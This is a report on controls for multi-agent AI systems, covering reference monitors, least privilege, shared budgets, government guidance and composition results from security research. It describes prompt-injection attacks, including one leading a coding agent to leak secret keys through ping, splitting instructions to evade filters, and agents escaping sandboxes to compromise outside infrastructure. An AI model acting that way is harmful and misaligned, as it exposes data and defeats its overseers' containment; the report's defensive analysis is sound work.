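# Control measures for multi-agent AI systems: what exists today and what is missing

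## Agents, groups of agents and kinds of control

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that can affect one another's information or actions. An insurer may run one agent that reads incoming claims and another that pays them. A programmer may start a coding agent that starts twenty more. Controls are measures that keep such a system within bounds, such as limits on what each agent may do, checks on what passes between agents, monitors, spending caps, and ways to stop a whole group at once. A common criticism is that most of these are single-agent controls under a new name. Judging that criticism requires some definitions and a way to tell single-agent controls from multi-agent ones.

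### What an agent is and how agents are linked

An agent is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop. The model generates text describing the next step, the software carries out that step through a tool (a web search, a database query, a payment), and the result goes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the task is done or something stops it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, does not count a fixed series of model calls without such a loop as an agent. The surrounding software matters for control because it can include an approval step, such as holding a payment the model proposes until a person agrees to it.

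The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. (Some security papers use the word for the agents themselves.)

Agents form a multi-agent system when they are linked, usually by messages, shared files or delegated tasks. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has all three. According to *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), the main agent starts a sub-agent with a message that sets out its job. The sub-agent begins with an empty conversation, works in the same folder as the other agents, and reports back when it finishes. A handoff is any transfer of a task, a result or context from one agent to another.

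Shared files are the easiest link between agents to overlook, because they can connect agents without anyone intending it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to a shared data store, described to each agent as its own scratch space. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one computation, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed. The paper recommends treating any state that agents share as a communication channel by separating it, giving each agent its own named part, and logging it. On that view, a firm with two "independent" agents writing to one document store already has a multi-agent system.

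Three arrangements of agents are common. In the first, an orchestrator splits a task among sub-agents, giving each one part. In the second, a router reads a request and sends it to the specialist agent that fits. In the third, agents work as peers with no central agent. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes an experiment in which any agent may message any other, and the researchers use the logs to work out which agents messaged each other. Researchers have also tried chains, stars, trees and meshes, and systems with fixed roles that pass work along in a set order. The arrangement affects what a control can monitor. An orchestrator that handles every handoff is a natural place for a check, but a group of peers has no such central point.

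### What organisations had deployed by mid-2026

Many companies ran agents by the middle of 2026, but few had designed them to work together, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. Companies mostly used agents internally, for work that a person or a program could check afterwards, or put tightly restricted agents in front of customers. Some customer-facing systems chained several agents, typically a router and its specialists. But the handoff went one way, the specialist received the whole original context, and often only one agent was active at a time, which left little room for misunderstanding between agents.

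Coding tools were the main exception, because they start worker agents to do parts of a job in parallel. Different employees' productivity agents could also interact by accident in a shared document, calendar or codebase. The acknowledgements list ten people who were consulted, so these findings are an informed impression rather than a count.

Surveys from the same period support this. In Deloitte's *path to agentic transformation*, a survey of 501 leaders at US organisations between April and June 2026, 15% reported scaled, orchestrated use of multiple agents. Every organisation in the sample was at least piloting agents, so the share among all organisations would be lower. Leah, a company that sells agents to enterprises, published an IDC study of more than 400 decision makers in which only 29% of agents interact with one another. That figure deserves less weight because the study promotes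 a product that would help agents interact.

The coding exception has meanwhile grown large. Companies use agents at scale most often in software development, according to an August 2026 McKinsey survey reported in NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain*. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* advertises tens to hundreds of parallel sub-agents in one session, and the feature is now generally available. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that the model first writes a script, which then directs the sub-agents. The orchestrator is therefore partly an ordinary program.

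How often coding agents delegate varies widely by product. *SWE Atlas* (2026) measured this on questions about large codebases. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, started at least one sub-agent in 96.5% and 98.9% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had a comparable delegation tool in Google's Gemini CLI but used it in only 1.1% and 0.3% of trials. In the version that Lyu and colleagues studied, Codex forbids sub-agents until the user permits them, which the user can do in one sentence.

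The largest number comes from Anthropic, which had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, by its own figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That count does not show how many of the agents were linked, or how. Overall, though, linked agents seem to be common in software development and mostly still planned elsewhere. Deloitte found that 25% of its respondents expect agents to coordinate across business functions within two years, and 58% within four.

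### What controls do, and who can apply them

Reid and colleagues sort controls by where they act in the sequence from risk factor to failure to consequence. Suppose a claims-triage agent describes each claim to a payment agent in free text. The free text is a risk factor because it makes an error more likely. If the payment agent then misreads the amount and overpays the customer, the misreading is the failure and the overpayment is the consequence.

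Prevention controls act before a failure, for example by requiring the amount to be entered in its own field. Recovery controls detect a failure under way and limit the damage, as a window for cancelling payments would. Assurance activities check whether the other controls work, for example by feeding deliberately faulty records into the system to see whether anything catches them. Foundational controls supply what the others depend on, such as agent identities, logs and shared records. They include the trace, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's or a group's messages, tool calls and results. Without a trace, nobody can establish afterwards whether the triage agent wrote the wrong amount or the payment agent misread the right one.

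Who can apply a control depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

- One organisation governs every agent. It can set permissions, change the software and switch things off anywhere in the system. This still holds if an outside vendor runs the underlying model for it.
- Several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, for instance on a marketplace whose operator sets the terms. Each controls its own agents and has to rely on the agreement for the others.
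- Agents meet on open networks, with no central authority. Counterparties may be unknown, and whatever common rules exist are ones that participants adopt voluntarily.

An organisation can change setting without deciding to. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends their own agent instead, the organisation's agent is now dealing with one that the organisation does not govern. Controls designed to cover every agent involved no longer do so.

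### When a link between agents matters

A failure in a multi-agent system may not be caused by interaction between the agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, distinguishes the cases by considering what would happen to the failure if the relation between the agents were removed. The survey identifies four roles that interaction can play.

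An *inherited* failure stays much the same when the agents are separated. The standard candidate is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text planted in what it reads as an instruction. If a line hidden in a claim form makes the triage agent mark the claim as urgent, it would do so even if there were no payment agent. A failure is *amplified* if it was possible without the link between agents but the link makes it more likely, longer-lasting or more damaging, as when the triage agent copies the hidden line into its handoff and the line reaches an agent that can move money. Failures *caused by composition* disappear when the parts are separated. For example, attackers have split a harmful instruction into fragments that are each harmless alone and take effect only once agents combine them. Finally, some failures, such as collusion, *exist only between agents*. Removing the relation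 between the agents would remove the failure being studied, so a researcher has to keep the relation and vary something else, such as which agents may communicate.

Few published evaluations test whether an attack succeeds because the agents are grouped. Among 44 evaluation works, Yang and colleagues found 21 that examine inherited or amplified failures, and only six of those also ran the attack against a single agent. Of the 36 works that test failures with no meaningful single-agent version, 12 varied the relation in question. So a report that an attack succeeded against a group of agents is usually weak evidence that the grouping contributed to its success.

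### The removal test and the maturity scale

The comparison that Yang and colleagues use for failures can be adapted to controls. The resulting removal test checks whether a control would have exactly the same information and take exactly the same actions if the links between the agents were gone. This report introduces the test, which is not established in the literature. A fair test removes the link but keeps the input, so the payment agent, for example, still receives the same claim record, but from a web form.

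If nothing changes, the control is a per-agent control, meaning its decision depends only on one agent's identity, inputs or actions. If something does change, the control is either an interaction control or a group control. An interaction control uses the relation between agents in its decision, such as who delegated a task or where a piece of data came from. A group control uses information combined from several agents, or acts on several at once. A relabelled control is a per-agent control presented as a control for multi-agent systems. The test classifies controls by what they can take into account, not by how much harm they prevent, so a relabelled control may still be useful, and may even be the best measure available.

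The test also does not show how mature a control is, but a rough scale is enough for that. A control is *proposed* when someone has described it, *prototyped* when someone has built it and run it under trial conditions, and *shipped* when it is part of something organisations can deploy. It is *independently tested in use* when people other than its makers have measured how it performs in a running system. This last level is the most demanding because a vendor's own figures do not count towards it.

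### A worked example

In the earlier insurance example, the triage agent reads claims, orders assessors' reports where it needs them, and hands approved claims to the payment agent. The insurer considers four controls, all meant to prevent failures.

| Control | What its decision uses | With the link cut | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list: the payment agent may call the payment tool and nothing else | One agent's identity and its attempted action | Works exactly as before | Per-agent |
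| Message schema: a claim record must have a claim number, policy number, date, amount and documents | The content of one agent's input | Works exactly as before on a record from a web form | Per-agent |
| Delegation check: the request must come from an agent with authority to approve this claim | Who passed the task to whom, and with what authority | Has no delegation left to check | Interaction |
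| Shared budget: the two agents together may spend $10,000 a day | The sum of both agents' spending | Falls apart into two separate budgets | Group |

The allow-list is easy to classify. The schema is harder, because it sits on the link between agents and because Reid and colleagues rate such structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures when one organisation owns all the agents. Its fields come from their claims example. But a schema alone only checks that the record is complete, so it would accept a well-formed record from any sender. It becomes an interaction control if a rule also checks the sender against a list of agents entitled to approve claims of that size.

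The delegation check works much like that rule. It is meant to catch a confused deputy, which is a program or agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from a party that lacks them. The allow-list lets the payment agent's call through because the agent is permitted to call the payment tool, but whether the call is legitimate depends on who asked for it.

The shared budget controls the two agents as a group, although it can look like a per-agent control because the ledger keeps adding up their spending even when only the messages between them are cut. The ledger still links the agents, since what one spends determines what the other may still do. Suppose that the triage agent has committed $4,000 to assessors' reports and the payment agent then requests $7,000. Separate limits of $10,000 would allow both, but a shared limit of $10,000 blocks the second because the total would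 be $11,000.

A cap of this kind also has to cover everywhere agents spend. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports survey data in which the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms at once and 21% of enterprises cannot halt runaway agent spending in real time. A budget set inside one platform would not cover spending on the other two.

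People who work on these systems disagree about which of these kinds of control deserve the effort. Some would secure each agent with established methods and rely on that to protect the group. Others would control the group directly, arguing that agents which are safe individually can still be unsafe together. A third group would connect fewer agents. In support of this view, Lyu and colleagues found that parallel sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly drawn programming tasks, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. Still others focus on agents with different owners, where no single organisation can impose any of these measures, and would give priority to building shared infrastructure such as identity registries and common logs.

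## The case for applying established security controls to every agent

One position is that a multi-agent system needs no new kind of control. Each agent is untrusted software with credentials, and operating systems and web browsers have contained untrusted software for decades by limiting what a program can reach and checking what it tries to do, without relying on it to behave well. On this view, doing the same for every agent would prevent most of the harm that a group of agents could cause. Supporters can add that most incidents so far happened because someone left out a control that security engineers already knew about.

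### The agent as untrusted software

Christodorescu and colleagues, security researchers at Google, Nvidia, three universities and elsewhere, give the argument in detail in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They write about agents in general rather than groups of agents. Their premise is that nobody can count on a model to refuse a malicious instruction. Researchers tried to harden image classifiers against manipulated inputs, but attackers repeatedly got past the defences. Attackers have had similar success against language models, without much more effort.

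The alternative is to enforce limits outside the model. A *reference monitor* is software that intercepts each action an agent requests, checks it against a security policy, and allows or rejects it. It works only if the agent cannot tamper with it and every request passes through it (complete mediation). The policy should grant only the permissions the task needs (least privilege) and restrict where information may go after the agent reads it.

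Suppose a claim form contains a hidden instruction for the insurer's payment agent to send customer records to an outside server. If the monitor blocks all network traffic except to the bank, the records won't reach that server. The block works whether the model followed the hidden instruction, made a mistake or had acquired a harmful goal in training.

The best reason to think that the approach extends to groups is that it works regardless of what causes an agent's actions. If the triage agent passes on the planted line, the payment agent receives another untrusted input but still cannot reach the outside server. This limit holds however many agents the payment agent works with. Tightening such limits also has predictable effects. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that, as long as the monitor works correctly, removing an action from the permitted set never permits an action that the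 policy already excluded.

The evidence is an analysis of eleven real attacks on agents. In one, a hidden instruction in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and run `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds. The agent put the secrets into the address for `ping` to look up, and the lookup delivered them to the attacker. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that can send data out, but not for `ping`. A stricter rule on commands or on network lookups would have stopped the attack, however persuasive the hidden instruction was.

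The eleven cases do not establish that most incidents come from absent controls, because the researchers selected them as representative and did not count all known incidents. The two cases they work through in the main text also each involve a single agent. At least six of the attacks violate least privilege, which engineers know how to apply, but all eleven violate secure information flow, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem for agents. Information-flow control attaches labels such as "confidential" to data and follows them through a program. A language model mixes everything it reads, so to be safe, the system must assume that the model's output carries every label from its input. Before long every piece of data has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Blocking all unknown servers is a cruder remedy that works today, but it also blocks legitimate uses.

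### What each control guarantees, and how other agents can undermine it

In practice, organisations build the reference monitor from several controls. Each control gives a useful assurance about one agent but depends on an assumption that a second agent can break.

A distinct identity lets other systems tell which agent is calling. The agent holds its own cryptographic key and proves this when it connects, and services reject any key that is missing from a central registry. This establishes that the caller holds the payment agent's key, but not where the decision to call came from. If the triage agent supplied a false amount, the payment agent will pay the wrong amount under a valid identity.

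Least privilege limits the damage that an agent can do directly. Safer implementations check permissions at every request and issue credentials that expire when the task ends, because an agent may no longer need a permission it received at start-up. But agents that communicate can combine their permissions. Suppose one agent can read customer records but has no network access, and another can send email but cannot read the records. Neither has more access than it needs, but if the first can message the second, together they can email the records to anyone.

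Splitting work among agents can still improve security, because each agent can then hold fewer permissions than one agent that does everything. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes this point in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It advises organisations using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to set up several narrow agents instead of a single all-powerful one.

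Allow-lists name the tools an agent may call and the network addresses it may contact, and a gateway outside the model rejects everything else. This control covers only the agent's direct requests, so something on the list may still pass a request along to something off it, as `ping` did. Another agent is an especially flexible intermediary. If the triage agent is allowed to message the payment agent, its messages can trigger anything on the payment agent's list.

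Sandboxing runs an agent's code in a closed environment, such as a virtual machine, that exposes only selected files and connections. A sound sandbox keeps a faulty or hijacked agent from affecting anything outside it. But separate sandboxes isolate agents from each other only if the agents share no resource they can write to. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which this condition was not met. OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes for internal training and evaluation, with some model-level safeguards off, and all the agents could use the same service for downloading software packages. They used that service to communicate across sandboxes and get past network restrictions. They then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker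 directing them.

Filters examine what an agent reads or produces. Some apply fixed rules, such as rejecting a claim record whose amount is not a number, and these guarantee the property they check. Others are trained classifiers that estimate whether a text contains an injected instruction. Classifiers reduce successful attacks, but persistent attackers have kept evading them. Both kinds check only the text that passes through them, so a filter at the edge of a system does not cover the messages that agents inside it send one another. Attackers can also get past filters by splitting instructions into fragments that look harmless.

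A case in IMDA's framework shows how a check on outside messages can miss risks from a company's own agents. Stability Solutions, a data-infrastructure company, has employees vet outside messages before they reach its first external-facing agent. But its internal agents select the data that goes into that agent's memory, so keeping trade secrets out of that memory depends partly on the internal agents' judgement.

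The software can pause before costly or irreversible actions until a person approves them. Organisations have to limit these pauses. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA also describes, scored its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%.

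Approval guarantees that someone agreed to an action, but it assumes that the action taken will be the one they reviewed. If a programmer approves a coding agent's request to run a script, and a second agent edits the script before it runs, the approval covers a version that nobody has read. This can happen without an attacker, because coding sub-agents commonly share a folder, as Codex's do. A large group of agents can also generate more requests than anyone can read carefully. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an action and how long they take, since rare rejections and quick responses may indicate that they are approving actions without checking them.

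Logs mostly help after an error, when someone has to work out what happened and undo it. They are trustworthy only if the agents cannot alter them. Even then, the cause of an agent's error may not appear in its own log. If the triage agent took "amount" to mean before tax and the payment agent took it to mean after tax, neither log would contain an obvious mistake, and the insurer would have to compare them to find the discrepancy.

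### Whether the Hugging Face incident refutes the view

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the agents' escape from their sandboxes does not count against the established principles, because the sandboxes did not follow them. The package service could send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf, so mediation was incomplete. Its shared writable storage opened a channel between runs that were supposed to be isolated. The agents could also use their access for downloading packages to gain general internet access, which violated least privilege.

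They are right about the fix. A download service that agents cannot write to, and that contacts only approved sources, would have closed both routes. By the removal test, it would also be a per-agent control. But complete mediation means covering every path, so any escape counts as a failure to apply it properly. The principle sets a goal but doesn't show that engineers can reach it. The paper concedes that such containment is hard to build and validate, particularly when it depends on large general-purpose services.

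Writing the policy is also hard. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent receives its task in ordinary language and may discover new steps as it works. Someone has to translate an instruction like "settle this claim, but share nothing sensitive" into exact rules, and existing approaches typically leave this to a language model without checking the result. Using a language model as the monitor too would reintroduce the unreliability the monitor is meant to remove.

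The problem is easier when the task hardly changes. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company that appears in IMDA's framework, runs a payroll agent under a new authorisation each month. The human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, gives the agent only reference numbers, and blocks any action outside the authorisation. The design is workable but unproven, since the case study includes no test results and the company sells this kind of infrastructure. The design is also of little use for an agent whose steps nobody can list in advance.

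### What official guidance asks for

Governments have largely adopted the established-controls approach, but they warn that groups of agents raise further problems. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from its Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced the guidance on 1 May.

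The agencies regard AI systems as IT systems and want organisations to secure them within existing cyber security programmes. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For each agent, they list measures that closely match the controls above: its own cryptographic identity, short-lived credentials, a permission check at each request, approved tools and versions, isolation, filters, human approval for high-impact actions, and logs that agents cannot write to. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

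ASD's ACSC and its partners also make recommendations that apply only where agents interact. Organisations should authenticate calls between agents, put strict boundaries on handoffs, and keep a unified log of all exchanges. Agents should not start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Evaluators should test agents both with and without other agents present. Most of these recommendations get a single line, with no explanation of how to build the control or evidence of how well it works.

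The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, with a person added for high-risk ones. This conflicts with the security argument. Christodorescu and colleagues consider language models too unpredictable to act as reference monitors, and an attacker who can mislead one model may be able to mislead the others. Joint approval may still catch ordinary mistakes, but it does not provide the firm limit that makes the established approach attractive.

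Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends hard limits over prompt instructions, such as blocking calls to a tool instead of telling the model not to make them. Each agent should have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Its permissions should expire, be non-transferable, and not exceed those of the person who authorised it. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when an agent acts for several users or starts sub-agents of its own.

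The newer version adds risks that arise between agents, including conflicting goals, unintended collusion and the uncontrolled spread of agents within a company. IMDA says that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of single agents. It covers controls for interaction in much less detail than the risks, with two in its sample table and references to other documents for longer lists. One control is to have agents exchange structured messages instead of free text. Like the insurer's message schema, this can be a per-agent control. The other is to limit shared memory, which acts on a link between agents. IMDA also recommends testing agents both individually and together, including what happens to the others when an attacker compromises one.

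The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans a document specifically about multi-agent systems but had not published a draft by 20 October 2026. The document would be an overlay, which adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to a particular kind of system. The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, with separate entries for single-agent and multi-agent systems. (The title follows an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) More than a year after the project's concept paper, only the predictive AI overlay had even an annotated outline. The plan gives some support to both sides, because NIST considers multi-agent systems different enough to need their own overlay but expects to build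 it from an existing catalogue.

NIST's other work on agents is at a similarly early stage. In January 2026 it published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In February it started a programme on interoperability, identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month it released *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper on a possible demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a 10 November talk on NIST's next steps. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and continues to accept feedback, according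 to the project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. On the maturity scale, NIST's multi-agent overlay and its identity demonstration are both still proposals.

### What binding law requires

None of this guidance is compulsory for private companies in general. Conventus Law, in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company there would therefore still be accountable if its agent made a wrongful payment.

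The EU AI Act regulates individual AI systems and models, and has no separate rules for groups of agents. For high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring and credit scoring, two provisions will cover interaction once they apply. Article 15 will require a system to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Annex IV will require technical documentation to describe, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems outside it. The Act's logging and human-oversight duties for high-risk systems correspond to two of the per-agent controls.

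How much this covers depends on what counts as one system. If a company sells a group of agents as a single product, the duties could plausibly extend to the whole group. If agents from different companies interact only once they are in use, each provider would answer for its own system. The required documentation might then show that the agents are connected, but the Act does not prescribe a control for that connection.

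### Whether these controls are enough

A critic can accept all of these controls and still doubt that they are enough. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both may have valid identities, minimal permissions and complete logs. The second agent can still block a refund that the first has promised a customer, even though neither has violated its policy.

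ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a more serious, hypothetical case involving planning, retrieval and execution agents. A small flaw in the orchestration makes the agents replan repeatedly and hand off unclear subtasks until the traffic strains the system. Partial failures then lead some agents to invent results, which later agents accept as true. The agencies attribute the damage to the system's interconnected structure rather than to any single bug, and they call traditional component-level analysis "insufficient". They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for hazards in how parts interact, even when each part works as designed. A hypothetical case cannot show how often such failures happen. Still, the agencies favour established controls, so their recognition of this limit in them carries some weight.

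Defenders can answer that a reference monitor can cover more than one agent. Christodorescu and colleagues allow it to span several enforcement points, such as network proxies and tool gateways. It could therefore cap the total number of handoffs, or let only one agent decide on refunds. But a cap on total handoffs is a group control, so defenders who include such rules agree with their critics about much of what to build. They would also need to find out which rules a particular group needs, and examining each agent separately may not reveal them.

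Experiments could show whether per-agent controls are enough. Researchers could run a group of agents with every per-agent control working, measure the harm that remains, and then add controls on the group to see how much of that harm disappears. The eleven attacks cannot answer this question because they show what happens when controls are missing or incomplete. Studies of attacks on groups do not yet answer it either, since Yang and colleagues found that few of them make even the simpler comparison with a single agent.

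## The case that a group of agents needs controls of its own

The opposing position is that a company can secure every agent and still have a dangerous system. Per-agent controls enforce rules on one agent at a time, but some harms depend on the combined behaviour of several agents, so a group can do damage even when every agent in it obeys its rules.

A group of agents can cause harm without an attacker or a faulty agent. Suppose a supplier's server can handle 500 requests a minute, and a company has ten purchasing agents that may each send 100 a minute. If all ten use their full allowance at once, they send 1,000 requests a minute and overload the server. Each agent's log would show that it kept to its limit.

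### Two versions of the claim

The claim can mean that rules for individual agents can never be enough or, more weakly, that they are not enough unless someone designs them with the whole group in mind.

The server example counts against the strong version, because if the company lowers each agent's limit to 50, ten agents cannot send more than 500 requests. By the removal test, the new limit is still a per-agent control, since it blocks an agent's 51st request whatever the other agents do. But whoever chose the number had to know how many agents there were and how much the server could handle. The lower limit also creates two problems. If only two agents are busy, they can use only 100 of the 500 requests, and if one agent starts an eleventh, the total can reach 550. A shared limit of 500, which is a group control, avoids both.

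The strong version of the case, that rules for individual agents cannot prevent joint harm, is always false if taken literally, because a company can prevent any such harm by forbidding its agents to do anything. The practical questions are how much useful work the rules still allow and whether anyone examined the group before writing them.

### A result from the 1980s

Computer security researchers met this problem when they tried to build secure systems from parts that different teams had checked separately. They wanted the systems to have *noninterference*, a property Goguen and Meseguer had defined in 1982. A system has it if changing the secret inputs, while keeping the public inputs the same, makes no difference to what an unprivileged user sees.

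A single run cannot show whether a system satisfies noninterference. If the secret is 1 and the output is 1, the system may have copied the secret, or it may print 1 whatever the secret is. *Hypercontracts* (2021) illustrates this with a small digital circuit. *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* (McLean, 1996) explains why this matters for building systems from parts. The existing general principle of composition covered properties that can be checked one run at a time, such as "the system never pays the same claim twice", but not noninterference.

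Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy noninterference but violate it when combined, according to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011). He raised the problem in 1987 and returned to it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). His result also covers a related property, nondeducibility on inputs, under which someone who sees only the public output cannot rule out any secret input.

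An example based on one by Wittbold and Johnson shows how the related property can fail:

- The first device flips a coin, shows the result to the secret side, and takes one secret bit in return. It then publishes 0 if the bit matches the coin and 1 if it does not. Anyone who sees only the published bit learns nothing about the secret bit, because the coin makes both outputs equally likely.
- The second device works on the secret side and has no public output, so it cannot leak anything by itself. It receives the coin result and a confidential one-bit message. If the message is 0, it returns the coin result unchanged, and if the message is 1, it returns the opposite.

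When someone connects the two devices, the published bit always equals the confidential message. The first device was safe only while the secret bit was independent of the coin, and the second device makes the secret bit depend on it.

Later work found ways around the problem. McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, which still holds when components that have it are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference also holds if the connection has no feedback, meaning that nothing a component sends out can affect its later inputs. They also found a way to connect components with feedback that preserves noninterference. In *Information-Flow Interfaces* (2020), each component comes with a statement of what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees, so a designer can check whether two components fit before connecting them.

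Strict noninterference is often impractical. Applied to trust instead of secrecy, it would forbid untrusted data from ever influencing trusted data, so an insurer could never pay a claim based on a form the customer filled in. *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (2021) therefore allows untrusted data to influence trusted data, but only through *endorsement*, an explicit step at which the program accepts untrusted data as trusted.

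This history supports the weak claim and counts against the strong one, but the solutions do not transfer easily to AI agents because they require parts with guaranteed behaviour. A language model has no such guarantee, so software outside the model would have to supply it. Feedback is also normal among agents, since an orchestrator assigns a task, reads the result and bases the next task on it. The one-way handoffs that Reid and colleagues found in customer-facing systems are closer to the case in which noninterference still holds.

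### Two agents that each follow Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule for limiting the damage from prompt injection, has the same weakness. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. If the agent needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

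The rule works because the most damaging attacks need all three properties. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads a spam message with a hidden instruction, collects private emails and forwards them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, has no private data to collect, or can write only to approved recipients.

Suppose that the insurer from the earlier example applies the rule to its two agents separately.

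| | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | External action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Yes, claim forms from the public | No | No |
| Payment agent | No, only internal claim records | Yes, the company's bank account | Yes, payments |
| Both, once connected | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents comply, but a customer could submit a claim form with a hidden instruction to pay a stranger's account. If the triage agent copies the instruction into the claim record and the payment agent follows it, the attack has used all three properties.

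A defender of the rule could reply that the insurer misapplied it, because the claim record contains text from the public even though another agent delivers it. The payment agent would then have all three properties and need supervision. This reading is sensible, and the coding agent in Meta's example already filters data by who wrote it. But this reading turns the rule into an interaction control, because the insurer has to trace the payment agent's input back through other agents to find out whether it complies.

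The insurer can fix this by applying the rule to the connected system. It identifies every route by which text can pass between agents, including shared files and delegated tasks, and checks whether any route combines all three properties. One does here, so the insurer has to remove a property or supervise its use. It could have a person approve each payment, which would be a form of endorsement, or let the agent pay only accounts that customers registered before making a claim. With the second option, the hidden account number would have no effect, although a customer could still receive money for a false claim.

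The direction of the link between agents matters, so adding up the properties of all connected agents would be too strict. If the payment agent sends confirmations to the triage agent but receives nothing from it, text from a claim form cannot reach the bank account. Meta similarly allows a single agent to browse the internet and later open internal systems if it turns off external communication in between.

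But agents that work together usually send messages both ways, and a large group will often have all three properties among its members. Applying the rule to the whole group could then require a person to approve almost everything. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits some uses badly and that people may confirm warnings blindly. It supports the rule with hypothetical cases and reports no tests, even on single agents.

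### Harm from combined capabilities

The Rule of Two concerns one dangerous combination of capabilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general method for finding others. It describes a system as a set of capabilities, with rules for which combinations produce new ones. Suppose one agent has capability *a*, another has capability *b*, and a forbidden capability *f* requires both, as emailing customer records to outsiders did in the earlier example. To check the group, a designer pools the agents' capabilities and applies the rules until they add nothing new. The group is unsafe if the final set contains *f*.

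Spera proves only the weak claim that a group may be unsafe even if each agent passes a safety check alone, and he acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. His conclusion that better design of the individual components cannot fix the problem goes too far, because a designer who knows about the combination can withhold *a* from every agent.

Spera's method needs a complete list of rules for how capabilities combine, which would be hard to write for agents that can create their own programs. Pooling also ignores the direction of links. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and the paper notes a provisional patent on the method. He found that 42.6% of 900 tool-use sequences from public benchmarks included a step with several prerequisites. Such combinations are therefore common in agents' work, but the figure does not show how many are dangerous.

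*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) makes a broader argument. It too holds that agents proven safe separately can be unsafe together, but its central results already apply to one agent. An agent might run a program and, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe then means predicting whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but a tester who can only observe the agent's responses may still have to try every possible context.

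These results concern the hardest possible cases, which can arise with a single agent, so they give no special reason to prefer group controls. They support using firm limits, such as blocked network access, over prediction.

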